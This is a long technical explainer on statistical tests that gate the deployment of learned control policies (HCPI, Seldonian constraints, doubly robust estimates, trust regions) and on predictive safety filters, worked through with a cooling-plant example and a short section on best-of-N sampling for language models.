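# Baseline-relative policy improvement and predictive safety filters for learned control

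## Background on learned controllers, baselines and two meanings of safety

A controller is a device or program that reads the condition of a machine and sets its inputs, such as valve positions, motor torques or temperature targets. In a learned controller, the rule that turns readings into inputs comes at least partly from data. Engineers usually obtain this rule through reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust it step by step to increase a numerical reward. Learned controllers can outperform hand-designed ones, but proving anything about them is much harder because the rule is often a neural network that is hard to interpret.

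Two lines of research address this problem. In safe policy improvement (SPI), engineers check before deployment whether recorded data show that the new controller is at least about as good as the one already in use. In the other, a safety filter between the controller and the machine passes or replaces each proposed action during operation. Researchers in the two lines mean different things by "safe". *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calls safety "an overloaded term" in reinforcement learning.

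### A cooling plant as a decision problem

The cooling plant of a large commercial building has to coordinate several chillers and respect temperature limits, and the owner would like to cut its electricity bill. It already has a controller, a program of fixed rules that engineers call the Sequence of Operations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments with a learned controller at two such facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller recommended setpoints, the target values that the existing controllers then tracked, and handed control back to the Sequence of Operations when no available action was safe. The engineers trained it offline, using only recorded data, because trial and error in a live building is expensive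 and unsafe.

Researchers usually describe such a plant as a Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* contains everything that affects what happens next, including room temperatures, the weather, the number of people in the building, and which chillers are running. The *action* is what the controller chooses, here the setpoints for the next few minutes. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward scores each step, for example by the electricity saved. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

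The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The methods also need the probabilities to stay constant over time, so that old records can be used to predict the future. This second assumption fails when a chiller loses efficiency with age or a building changes tenants. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that their guarantees are only approximate when an application does not exactly fit the model.

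To compare policies, one needs a single number for each. The *performance* of a policy π, written ρ(π), is the expected sum of its discounted rewards from the start state:

ρ(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a common choice in experiments, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as one now. E is the average over all the runs that chance could produce, good and bad.

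The *baseline policy* is the one a new policy has to match. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give the policy currently in use as their example, and the recorded data normally come from running it. In data-centre cooling, the operating record is a good reason to trust the baseline. Rule-based policies have kept data centres at suitable temperatures for many years, according to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), while an unreliable learned policy can overheat the equipment and interrupt critical services. SPI itself does not require a good baseline, but if the baseline is bad, the performance it guarantees is about as bad.

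Filters also need a *constraint set*, which specifies the states the machine may occupy and the inputs it may receive. A state outside the set is called a forbidden state. For the cooling plant, the state constraints might cap every room at 27 °C, and the input constraints reflect what the compressors can deliver.

### Better on average, and more dangerous

The numbers in the following table are invented. In this example, the plant receives points each day for saving energy, but none on a day when any room exceeds its temperature limit. One day has no effect on the next.

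| | Baseline policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a normal day | 100 | 110 |
| Days with overheating | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Average points per day | 99.9 | 107.8 |

The new policy performs almost 8% better on average but overheats a room twenty times as often. Over a 100-day season, the baseline has a 90% chance of never exceeding the limit (0.999^100), while the new policy has a 13% chance (0.98^100). The new policy is the better choice only if performance is the sole criterion.

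A designer could fix this case by adding a penalty for overheating, and a penalty of more than about 416 points per overheating day would put the baseline ahead. But someone has to choose the penalty, and if they set it too low, the ranking will be wrong with no warning. Wet Chicken, a standard test problem that Scholl's group uses, has a similar tension. A boat gets more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. A policy that drifts near the edge and occasionally falls can easily collect more reward than one that stays far upstream.

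### The two guarantees

Written as a formula, the SPI guarantee is:

Pr( performance of new policy ≥ performance of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The margin ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated risk that the guarantee fails. Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy without a margin, as one whose true performance is no worse than the baseline's. With a margin, the term "improvement" is loose, because a policy slightly worse than the baseline also satisfies the formula.

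The probability is over datasets. Scholl and colleagues mark this with a subscript to stress that the dataset generated by the baseline is the random quantity. If the owner of the plant repeatedly collected a season of records under the same baseline and ran the same algorithm on each set, the resulting policy would fall short by more than ζ in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The guarantee does not cover the share of days on which the new policy does well. The expectation inside the brackets already averages over good and bad days, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 is compatible with the overheating in the table. Thomas and colleagues note that calling a policy safe in this sense states a belief about it, given the data, and that the same policy could count as safe on one dataset and not on another.

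The guarantee for a filter has a different event inside the brackets. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, define safe operation at a probability level p as:

Pr( state and input constraints hold at every time step ) ≥ p

This definition of safety involves no average and no comparison with another policy, and a single violation at any time makes the whole run unsafe. The machine in this setting is deterministic, but the engineer does not know its exact parameters and has only a probability distribution over them, based on the data. The probability therefore describes uncertainty about the true machine. A level of p = 0.95 means that, with probability at least 0.95, the machine never breaks the limits, not that it may break them in five steps out of a hundred.

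A promise about every future time step makes sense only if chance settles the uncertainty once, as with unknown parameters, or if the disturbances stay within fixed bounds. If every day brought a new, independent risk of overheating, however small, the chance of never overheating would shrink towards zero. Even the cautious baseline in the table has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten years of daily operation without overheating. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, describe the bounded version as the worst-case paradigm, in which the controller must keep the machine out of harmful states under every disturbance within the bounds. The formula then contains no probability, and the guarantee depends entirely on whether the bounds are right.

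Keeping the constraints satisfied also takes more than checking them at every step. Hess's group distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from safe states, from which some sequence of actions will keep them satisfied from then on. They give the example of a vehicle that approaches an obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from the obstacle, it has not yet collided but no controller can prevent a collision. A useful filter therefore has to predict whether the constraints can still be satisfied in the future.

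Neither guarantee implies the other. SPIBB, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and guarantees nothing about the actual safety of the resulting policy. Conversely, a filter that kept every chiller at full power might never let a room overheat, but it would greatly increase the electricity bill. Wabersich and Zeilinger state that their filter only has to keep the system safe and need not control it well.

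Some methods combine the two meanings of safety, so their guarantees contain one probability inside another. Galesloot and colleagues compute the improved policy with a shield, which removes actions whose risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high. With probability at least 1 − δ over datasets, a system that takes any remaining action, followed by the safest available actions, has a probability of at least 1 − θ of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. Their experiments use δ = 0.1 in all four test problems and θ = 0.2 in three of them, where the shield can allow an action with a 20% chance of failing to reach the target safely even when its guarantee holds.

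### Before deployment and during operation

An SPI method takes in a log of past operation and returns a whole policy. The algorithm from Thomas's group searches one part of the data for a candidate policy and tests it on the rest. The test uses importance sampling, which reweights recorded results to estimate how well the candidate would have performed. The algorithm then returns either the new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the old controller stays. Petrik's group considers this all-or-nothing choice too limiting and combines the two policies state by state, using the baseline where the model of the plant is poor. Both methods run only before deployment, so they don't adjust the policy if a heat wave later drives the plant into conditions the log barely covers.

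At each time step, a predictive safety filter receives the current state and a proposed action, and solves an optimisation problem to check whether further actions could then bring the machine to a known safe set. If so, the proposed action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the closest safe action it can find. It doesn't need access to the controller's internals, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that it could equally well supervise a human driver. It does need a model of the machine with a trustworthy error bound, and enough computing power to finish the search before the next action is due, a deadline that SPI methods don't have.

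In the cooling experiments, offline training on recorded data and the handover to the old rules, the Sequence of Operations, were rough counterparts of these two ideas. A handover rule does not by itself guarantee safety, because it helps only if it switches control while the Sequence of Operations can still keep the rooms cool.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these methods includes mathematical proofs and simulations. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but it cannot show that a particular plant meets them. In simulation, researchers know the true dynamics and can repeat an experiment thousands of times, so they can examine the worst runs as well as the average, but simulation cannot establish that the simulated machine behaves like the real one. The usual measure of the worst runs is the 1%-CVaR, the mean result over the worst 1% of runs.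 Estimating it takes many repetitions. Scholl's group ran each algorithm 10,000 times, so the mean is taken over 100 runs, while Galesloot's 1,000 repetitions leave ten.

Experiments on physical machines, or with people at the controls, include sensor noise, delays and human habits that a simulator may leave out. They can show that a method works on that machine under those conditions, but they are nearly always too short to show that a rare failure is rare. The new policy in the table, which overheats a room one day in fifty, would have about a 13% chance of completing a 100-day trial without an incident. Even a trial of that length with no incidents cannot rule out a daily risk of 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

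Records from systems in use can cover conditions that no experimenter thought of, and far more hours than experiments do. They may still be too short for the rarest events. Hess's group cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to demonstrate a commonly required level of safety. These records also seldom show what would have happened without the method, because operators change equipment, staff and rules, and rarely keep an identical plant running on the old controller.

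## Statistical tests a policy must pass before deployment

Suppose the owner of the cooling plant has several seasons of records from the old controller and is considering a new one. The owner can use those records to estimate the new policy's performance without a trial run, work out how much the estimate might overstate it, and deploy the policy only if the pessimistic figure is still good enough. High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), the algorithm Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, works this way. Most of the later methods in this section fix one of its weaknesses.

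### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The data are trajectories, each a complete run of states, actions and rewards, such as one day at the plant. The return R(τ) of a trajectory τ is its discounted sum of rewards, which HCPI rescales so that the worst possible run scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chance of its start state, the probability that the policy picks each recorded action, and the probability that the plant then moves to each recorded next state. The start and the plant are the same for both policies, so those factors cancel when one divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the baseline. What remains is the importance weight:

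w(τ) = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_base(aₜ | sₜ)

The engineer needs no model of the chillers to compute this, only the probabilities with which each policy picks its actions. Multiplying each recorded return by its weight gives an estimate that is correct on average:

E_base[ w(τ) R(τ) ] = Σ Pr(τ | base) · [ Pr(τ | new) / Pr(τ | base) ] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | new) · R(τ) = ρ(π_new)

The drawback of importance weighting is high variance. Suppose a task has ten steps and two actions, A and B. The baseline picks each with probability 0.5, while the candidate picks A with probability 0.9. Every A in a recorded run multiplies its weight by 1.8, and every B multiplies it by 0.2. A run of ten As gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357, and a run with five of each gets 0.006. Among 10,000 baseline runs, about ten contain only As, and on average those ten account for 35% of the total weight. Runs with at least eight As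 make up 5.5% of the data and account for 93% of the weight.

Part of this variance is avoidable. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on actions at steps 4 to 10, so we can multiply it by only the first three ratios. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this step-wise version and warn that even its variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps.

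### The HCPI algorithm

HCPI has four steps:

1. The user sets a required performance ρ₋ and a tolerated error probability δ.
2. The algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. It searches the training set for one candidate policy. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that this policy would get on the larger test set. If the prediction reaches ρ₋, the policy's score is its estimated performance, and otherwise the score is the predicted bound itself. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.
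4. It computes the candidate's lower bound on the test set. If the bound is at least ρ₋ it returns the candidate, and if not it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm evaluates only one policy on the test set because each extra test is another chance of error. If it tried two policies on the same data and accepted whichever passed, it could accept a bad one with probability up to 2δ.

With few trajectories, the search tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. To prevent this, HCPI can restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy, and choose the mixing proportion α by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training set to check the result. At α = 0.5, an action that has probability 0.4 under the baseline must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the mixture. Mixing also limits the weights. In the ten-step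 task, no ratio could exceed 1.5 at this α, and no weight could exceed 58.

The guarantee is relative to ρ₋, which Thomas's group set to an estimate of the baseline's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass without any statistical error. Several later methods avoid this problem by directly testing the difference in performance between the new policy and the baseline.

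### Three lower bounds

A concentration inequality limits how far an average can stray from its true value, whatever the shape of the distribution. The simplest is Hoeffding's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ sample mean − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest value a weighted return could take. In the ten-step task b is 357. With 10,000 test trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.4, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.1 would take about 19 million trajectories, or more than 50,000 years at one a day.

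A normal approximation uses the spread of the weighted returns instead of their largest possible value. The mean squared weight is (0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²)¹⁰ = 1.64¹⁰ ≈ 141, so the standard deviation is at most about 11.9. The margin is at most 1.645 × 11.9 / √10,000, or about 0.2. This is still wide, but a large improvement could pass the test.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived an exact lower bound on a policy's expected return. They reduce every importance-weighted return above a threshold c to c. This cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. They then apply an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance and depends much less on the range of the returns than Hoeffding's inequality does. Lowering c discards more of the policy's real performance, but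 raising it widens the margin of error, so they choose c using one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

One comparison of lower bounds on a policy's expected return used 100,000 trajectories from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although values above a billion were possible. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, the empirical Bernstein inequality without truncation gave −129,703, and the truncated version gave 0.154.

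The gain is smaller in the ten-step task. If every return were 1, the untruncated Bernstein margin would be about 0.63. Truncating at 40 would leave a total shortfall of about 0.46, most of which would be performance lost by truncation.

HCPI can use this truncated bound or either of two approximations. Student's t-test treats the sample mean as normally distributed. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data with replacement and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their means. HCPI draws 2,000 such samples and uses a variant called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew. Thomas's group calls the algorithm "safe" when it uses the truncated bound, which is a concentration inequality, and "semi-safe" when it uses either approximation, because these add an assumption that is reasonable but false. To compare error rates, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution,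 which has a long upper tail, and repeated this 100,000 times.

| Bound | Added assumption | Status | Errors in the gamma test (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | Exact | None at any sample size |
| Student's t-test | The sample mean is normally distributed | Approximate | Below 5% in small samples, near 5% in large ones |
| BCa bootstrap | Resampling reproduces the distribution of the mean | Approximate | About 5% at every sample size |

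The t-test tends to err on the cautious side here because a small sample usually misses the rare large values, which makes its mean too low. In the ten-step task, there is a 91% chance that none of 100 runs consists of ten As. But this caution isn't guaranteed, and neither approximation has been proven valid for finite samples. The gamma distribution is also an easy test case, with a skewness (a standard measure of lopsidedness) of 1.4, compared with about 27 for the weights in the ten-step task.

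"Exact" has its own conditions. The trajectories have to be independent, the recorded action probabilities correct, and the plant unchanged.

### Constraints in place of a single score

Given enough data, HCPI would accept the overheating policy from the previous section's invented example, because it tests nothing except the score. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, let the user state separately what must not happen. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies one or more measures gᵢ of undesirable behaviour, each with its own error probability δᵢ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

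Pr( gᵢ(policy returned) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

while it pursues its main objective as well as it can. The algorithm selects and tests a candidate as HCPI does, but the candidate has to pass a test for every constraint. Algorithms that use approximations such as the t-test are "quasi-Seldonian". On this view, the earlier guarantees of improvement are the special case with one constraint, that the main objective must not get worse.

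The framework moves work from the user to the designer, who specifies in advance which kinds of constraint the algorithm accepts and builds the statistical test for them. For a control problem, the user does not have to choose a penalty for overheating and only has to recognise bad behaviour in a record. The plant's owner could mark each day on which a room overheated, and g would be the frequency of such days under the new policy minus their frequency under the baseline. In the example, g is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019, which is a violation.

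Thomas and colleagues applied the idea to simulated insulin dosing and to a prediction problem that doesn't involve control. They predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams, requiring the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, but the two Seldonian variants did not.

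Rare events are hard to constrain this way. Even with records from the new policy itself, the owner would need about 3,000 days without overheating to show at 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 1,000 days. A graded measure, such as how close each room came to its limit, needs far less data, but the user has to trust that it reflects the risk of overheating. The framework also does not prevent behaviour that the user never thought to exclude, as its inventors point out.

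### Actions the baseline never takes

Importance sampling can reweight only the trajectories that were recorded. If the new policy takes an action that the baseline never takes in that state, the records don't show what follows from that action, and the estimate is biased. If returns are scaled so that their minimum is 0, the bias is downward, because the missing trajectories count as 0, the worst possible return. A lower bound computed this way therefore remains valid.

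HCPI would also be useless for the cooling plant, because it cannot certify an improvement over a deterministic baseline except through sampling error. The Sequence of Operations follows fixed rules, so it always takes the same action in the same state. The baseline probability of every recorded action is therefore 1, no probability ratio can exceed 1, and no weighted return can exceed the recorded one. A candidate that follows the fixed rules with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps would get a weight of 0.35 on every trajectory, so its estimated performance would be 35% of the baseline's even if the candidate were excellent.

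A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias. In the same example, it would give the candidate the same estimated performance as the baseline, whatever the effects of the unseen actions. HCPI uses this variant to rank candidates during the search but not in the final test.

To fix this, the owner can collect new data by letting the old controller vary its setpoints at random, within limits that the engineers consider harmless, and recording the probability of each choice. If the setpoints vary too little, the weights become large again. For example, if the controller tries the alternative action only one time in ten, a candidate that always takes it can get a weight of 10¹⁰ over ten steps.

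### Wrong or unknown logging probabilities

Errors in the recorded probabilities multiply in the same way. Suppose the log of the ten-step task gives the baseline's probability of action A as 0.5, but a rounding rule in the software made the actual probability 0.55. The expected ratio at each step is then 0.55 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 1.08 instead of 1. Over ten steps it grows to 1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16, so if every run had the same return, the estimate would be more than twice the true value. More data would make the bound tighter around the wrong number. Checking the average weight would catch this error. The expected average is 1 when the probabilities are right and no actions are missing, and with 10,000 trajectories the observed average should lie within about 0.25 of that.

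When human operators ran the plant, nobody knows the probabilities at all, and they have to be estimated along with everything else. Doubly robust estimates are the usual answer. They combine importance weights with a model that predicts rewards. For a single decision, Jiang and Li give the form

estimate = V̂(s) + w · ( r − R̂(s, a) )

where R̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the reward for action a in state s, and V̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions the new policy would take. The weight now multiplies only the model's error. If the model predicted 0.75, the record shows 0.80 and the weight is 1.8, the correction is 0.09, whereas plain importance sampling would enter 1.44. For sequences of decisions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the last:

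Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · ( rₜ + γ Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here wₜ is the ratio for step t alone, and Q̂ is the model's prediction of all remaining reward. If the ratios are known and the model comes from separate data, the estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, and a good model makes it much less variable. However, Jiang and Li's variance formula includes the randomness of the rewards and the plant, which remains even with a perfect model. The truncated bound requires nonnegative values, so it does not apply directly to doubly robust values, which can be negative. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead.

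The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the action probabilities are unknown, its bias disappears as the data grow if either the estimated probabilities or the reward model has the right form. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for single-step decisions, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), which is about 0.1 at n = 10,000, their product shrinks like n^(−1/2), or 0.01, and is no worse than ordinary sampling noise.

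This result also assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the outcome. That assumption would fail if an operator turned up the cooling because a crowd was arriving and the plant didn't record visitor numbers, and no one could detect the failure from the data.

### Testing again after a failure

An owner whose candidate policy fails will probably collect another month of data and try again. HCPI has an incremental version for this, called Daedalus. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of Daedalus accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to min(kδ, 1). At δ = 0.05, the original bound was 10% for any number of rounds, while the corrected bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds and gives no guarantee from then on.

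The new figure comes from Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance of at least one error by the sum of the chances of each error. If the rounds were independent, the risk after 20 rounds would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the smaller figure holds.

An owner who plans the number of rounds in advance can divide δ among them. For 20 rounds and a total risk of 5%, each test runs at δ = 0.0025, which widens Hoeffding's margin by 41%. Keeping the original margin would take twice as many trajectories, which seems a modest requirement.

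Reusing test data is a subtler problem. Daedalus empties its test set whenever it accepts a policy. Thomas's group recommends a version that keeps the old test data, so that each later test has more data. But the result of an earlier test determines which policy collects the next data, those data shape the next candidate, and the algorithm then tests that candidate partly on the old test set. The estimates may therefore be biased. The group argues that the effect is small compared with the caution built into its concentration inequality. This is plausible, but the proof covers this version only until the first change of policy.

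### Choosing among thousands of candidates

Setting aside test data keeps the search for a candidate from biasing the test, but it leaves less data for both the search and the test. The alternative is to test every candidate on all the data and divide δ by the number of candidates, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 2,949 candidates, this nearly doubles Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05.

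*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the full dataset for both selection and testing without correcting for every candidate. Its method, safe noisy policy learning, relies on a selection step that hardly depends on any single record. A selection is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, a condition borrowed from research on data privacy. Such a selection cannot have adapted much to chance patterns in the dataset, so a limited correction makes the later test valid.

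SNPL computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds random noise to both the bound and the passing threshold, and keeps the first few candidates that pass (ten in the experiments). It then recomputes their bounds without noise, at a stricter error level that accounts for having already looked at the data. It returns the candidate with the best estimated goal value among those that still pass every constraint, or the baseline if none pass.

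The main test used about 13,000 records from a randomised experiment at a large technology company, which wanted to send text messages to the users most likely to stay because of them. A new policy had to improve retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. Cho's group simulated runs by drawing datasets from these records with replacement, and had to judge success against estimates of the true values. With exact bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, against at most 34% for data splitting and Bonferroni, and none of its policies broke a constraint. In the same experiments, a data-splitting method with approximate bounds reached an error rate of 0.44, where 0.1 was allowed, on datasets of 500 records or fewer.

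SNPL suits large sets of candidates whose differences are small compared with the noise. On synthetic data with clearer differences and 2,500 candidates, it found an improvement in 20% of runs, while Bonferroni found one in 54% and the best data split in 51%. SNPL also assumes that the logging probabilities are known and have a fixed minimum, and that decisions are single-step, so one person's treatment does not affect the next person's situation. The single-step assumption fails for a chiller, because each setpoint affects the building's next state.

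### Leaving uncertain cases to the baseline

Under HCPI's all-or-nothing choice, a policy that is clearly better in summer and doubtful in winter may fail because of the winter. Sawarni's group lets a policy abstain. Their method also covers single-step decisions, with two possible treatments, and has these stages:

1. On half of the training data, find the policy with the highest estimated value, and collect all others whose value is too close to tell apart from it.
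2. Turn each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
3. On the other half, choose among the abstaining policies. An abstention counts as the average of the two treatments plus a small bonus p, so a larger bonus makes the chosen policy more cautious.
4. Let the baseline decide wherever the chosen policy abstains, and compute a lower bound on the combined policy's gain over the baseline from separate test data.

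The method repeats this for k values of the bonus, runs each test at error level δ/k, and returns the first policy whose lower bound is positive. Abstention helps the test because each case where the combined policy agrees with the baseline adds exactly zero to the estimated difference, so its outcome adds no noise. SPIBB also falls back on the baseline in individual states, but it chooses those states by counting observations.

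In simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions, Sawarni and colleagues' method kept the rate of harmful replacements at or below the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than two versions of HCPI, and the policies it accepted improved more on average. With 500 or fewer records, simply testing the policy with the highest estimated value did better. Sawarni and colleagues' method is semi-safe in HCPI's terms because its test uses a normal approximation.

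### Changes after the data were collected

Every bound so far assumes a plant that does not change. If the plant changes, a larger dataset does not help, since it usually includes older data. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" offers a practical remedy in a footnote, which is to retrain the policy every day, as companies that place online advertisements commonly do. This works where one day produces enough data for a new test, but a cooling plant does not produce that much data in a day.

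Sawarni's group has a partial mathematical answer. Suppose the outcomes of the two treatments may have shifted since the data were collected, by a Wasserstein distance of at most α. This distance is roughly the average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the worst case, a policy that commits to one treatment loses α, because the whole shift can fall on that treatment, while a policy that tosses a coin between the two loses only α/2. Maximising the worst-case value is therefore the same as learning with abstention at a bonus of p = α/2.

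This gives the bonus a meaning, but someone still has to supply α, and no one can determine from past records alone how much the future will differ. The result also assumes a coin toss in cases where the deployed method uses the baseline, and it does not extend the guarantee of improvement to the changed environment.

### The same gate for language models

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied this kind of test to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. The baseline is a single response (N = 1). A larger N always raises the score, but the score is only a stand-in for what the user wants. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers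 could peak and then fall.

The policy here maps a prompt to a whole response, so each decision has one step. Importance weights normally require the probability of each response, which companies that rent access to a model often cannot see. Best-of-N makes those probabilities unnecessary. If a response outscores a fraction F of what the model would write for the same prompt, best-of-N produces it N·F^(N−1) times as often as the model alone (a longer formula covers identical responses). At N = 8, the top response gets a weight of 8 and the median response gets 1/16. F can be estimated by sampling more responses and comparing scores. Best-of-N also avoids the problem of unseen actions, since it produces only responses that the model could have written by itself.

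The procedure needs a log with one response and one true reward per prompt, such as whether the answer was correct. Schweisthal's group uses this log and the extra samples to compute a doubly robust estimate of the gain over N = 1 for each candidate N, and lower bounds that hold for all candidates at once. The procedure then uses the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stays with N = 1.

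If α is the tolerated error, the chosen N is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1 − α, minus a term that shrinks to zero as the log grows. The guarantee is therefore approximate for a log of fixed size. It also applies to the average over prompts, so the chosen N may make answers to some kinds of question worse.

The experiments used three small models with two to four billion parameters. For Qwen3.5-4B with a weak scoring program, using N = 256 every time often did harm. Choosing the N with the highest estimated value did harm less often, and requiring a positive lower bound made harm rarer still but did not eliminate it.

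Large values of N remain difficult for the same reason as the ten-step task. The mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), which is about 128 at N = 256, close to the 141 there. In synthetic tests, Schweisthal and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time at both N = 8 and N = 256, but the average interval width grew from 0.052 to 0.455.

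## What is proved for policies that stay close to the baseline

HCPI and its successors test a policy after the search has found it. The methods in this section restrict the search, so that a theorem bounds the loss of any policy they can return. Some allow only small changes from the baseline in any state, while others allow large changes where data are plentiful.

### Conservative policy iteration

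Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a policy can move in one step without getting worse. Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and let V_π(s) be the same quantity when π also chooses the first action. The *advantage* of the action is A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which is positive if the action is better than π's average in that state.

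The performance-difference identity expresses the gain of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_π(s, a) ]

The average is over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions that π′ takes. The proof uses the fact that an advantage equals, on average, rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). If we add these terms along a run of π′, discounting each step, every V cancels except the first, which leaves the return of π′ minus the value of π at the start.

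The difficulty is that the data come from states that π visits. New setpoints may look better in all of those states and still drive the building into others, where they do badly. Conservative policy iteration (CPI) therefore moves only part of the way. It follows π′ with probability α at each step and π otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits, and ε the largest absolute value of that advantage in any single state. Then

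ρ(mixture) − ρ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

The subtracted term accounts for the change in which states are visited. After t steps, the mixture has departed from π with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and the proof uses a worst-case bound from the point of departure onward.

Suppose γ = 0.95, Ā = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. If the visited states stayed the same, switching completely to π′ would gain 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The bound guarantees a gain only for α below about 0.28%, and the largest guaranteed gain is about 0.00013, near α = 0.14%. CPI then repeats the procedure from the new policy. Because the steps are so small, it needs very many of them.

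*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* points out that CPI also requires a way to restart the environment from a chosen distribution of states, so that it can estimate advantages accurately enough. This is easy in a simulator, but the owner of a cooling plant cannot repeatedly return a real building to the state it was in on a hot afternoon.

### Trust regions

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman and colleagues, 2015), known as TRPO, extended the CPI bound from mixtures to any new policy. Let D be the largest share of probability that the new policy moves between actions in any state, and let ε now be the largest absolute advantage of any action. The guaranteed gain is the one estimated on the old policy's states, minus a penalty of

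4γε/(1 − γ)² · D²

At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 152D². Moving 3% of the probability in every state (D = 0.03) gives an estimated gain of at most 0.12 and a penalty of 0.14, so the theorem cannot guarantee that any change of that size is an improvement.

In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and takes larger steps. It limits the average distance between the policies instead of the largest, estimates advantages from samples and solves the resulting problem approximately. Each change removes a condition of the theorem. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017, is simpler. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave the range, because all states share one network and an update that improves the policy in one state can push the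 ratio out of range in another.

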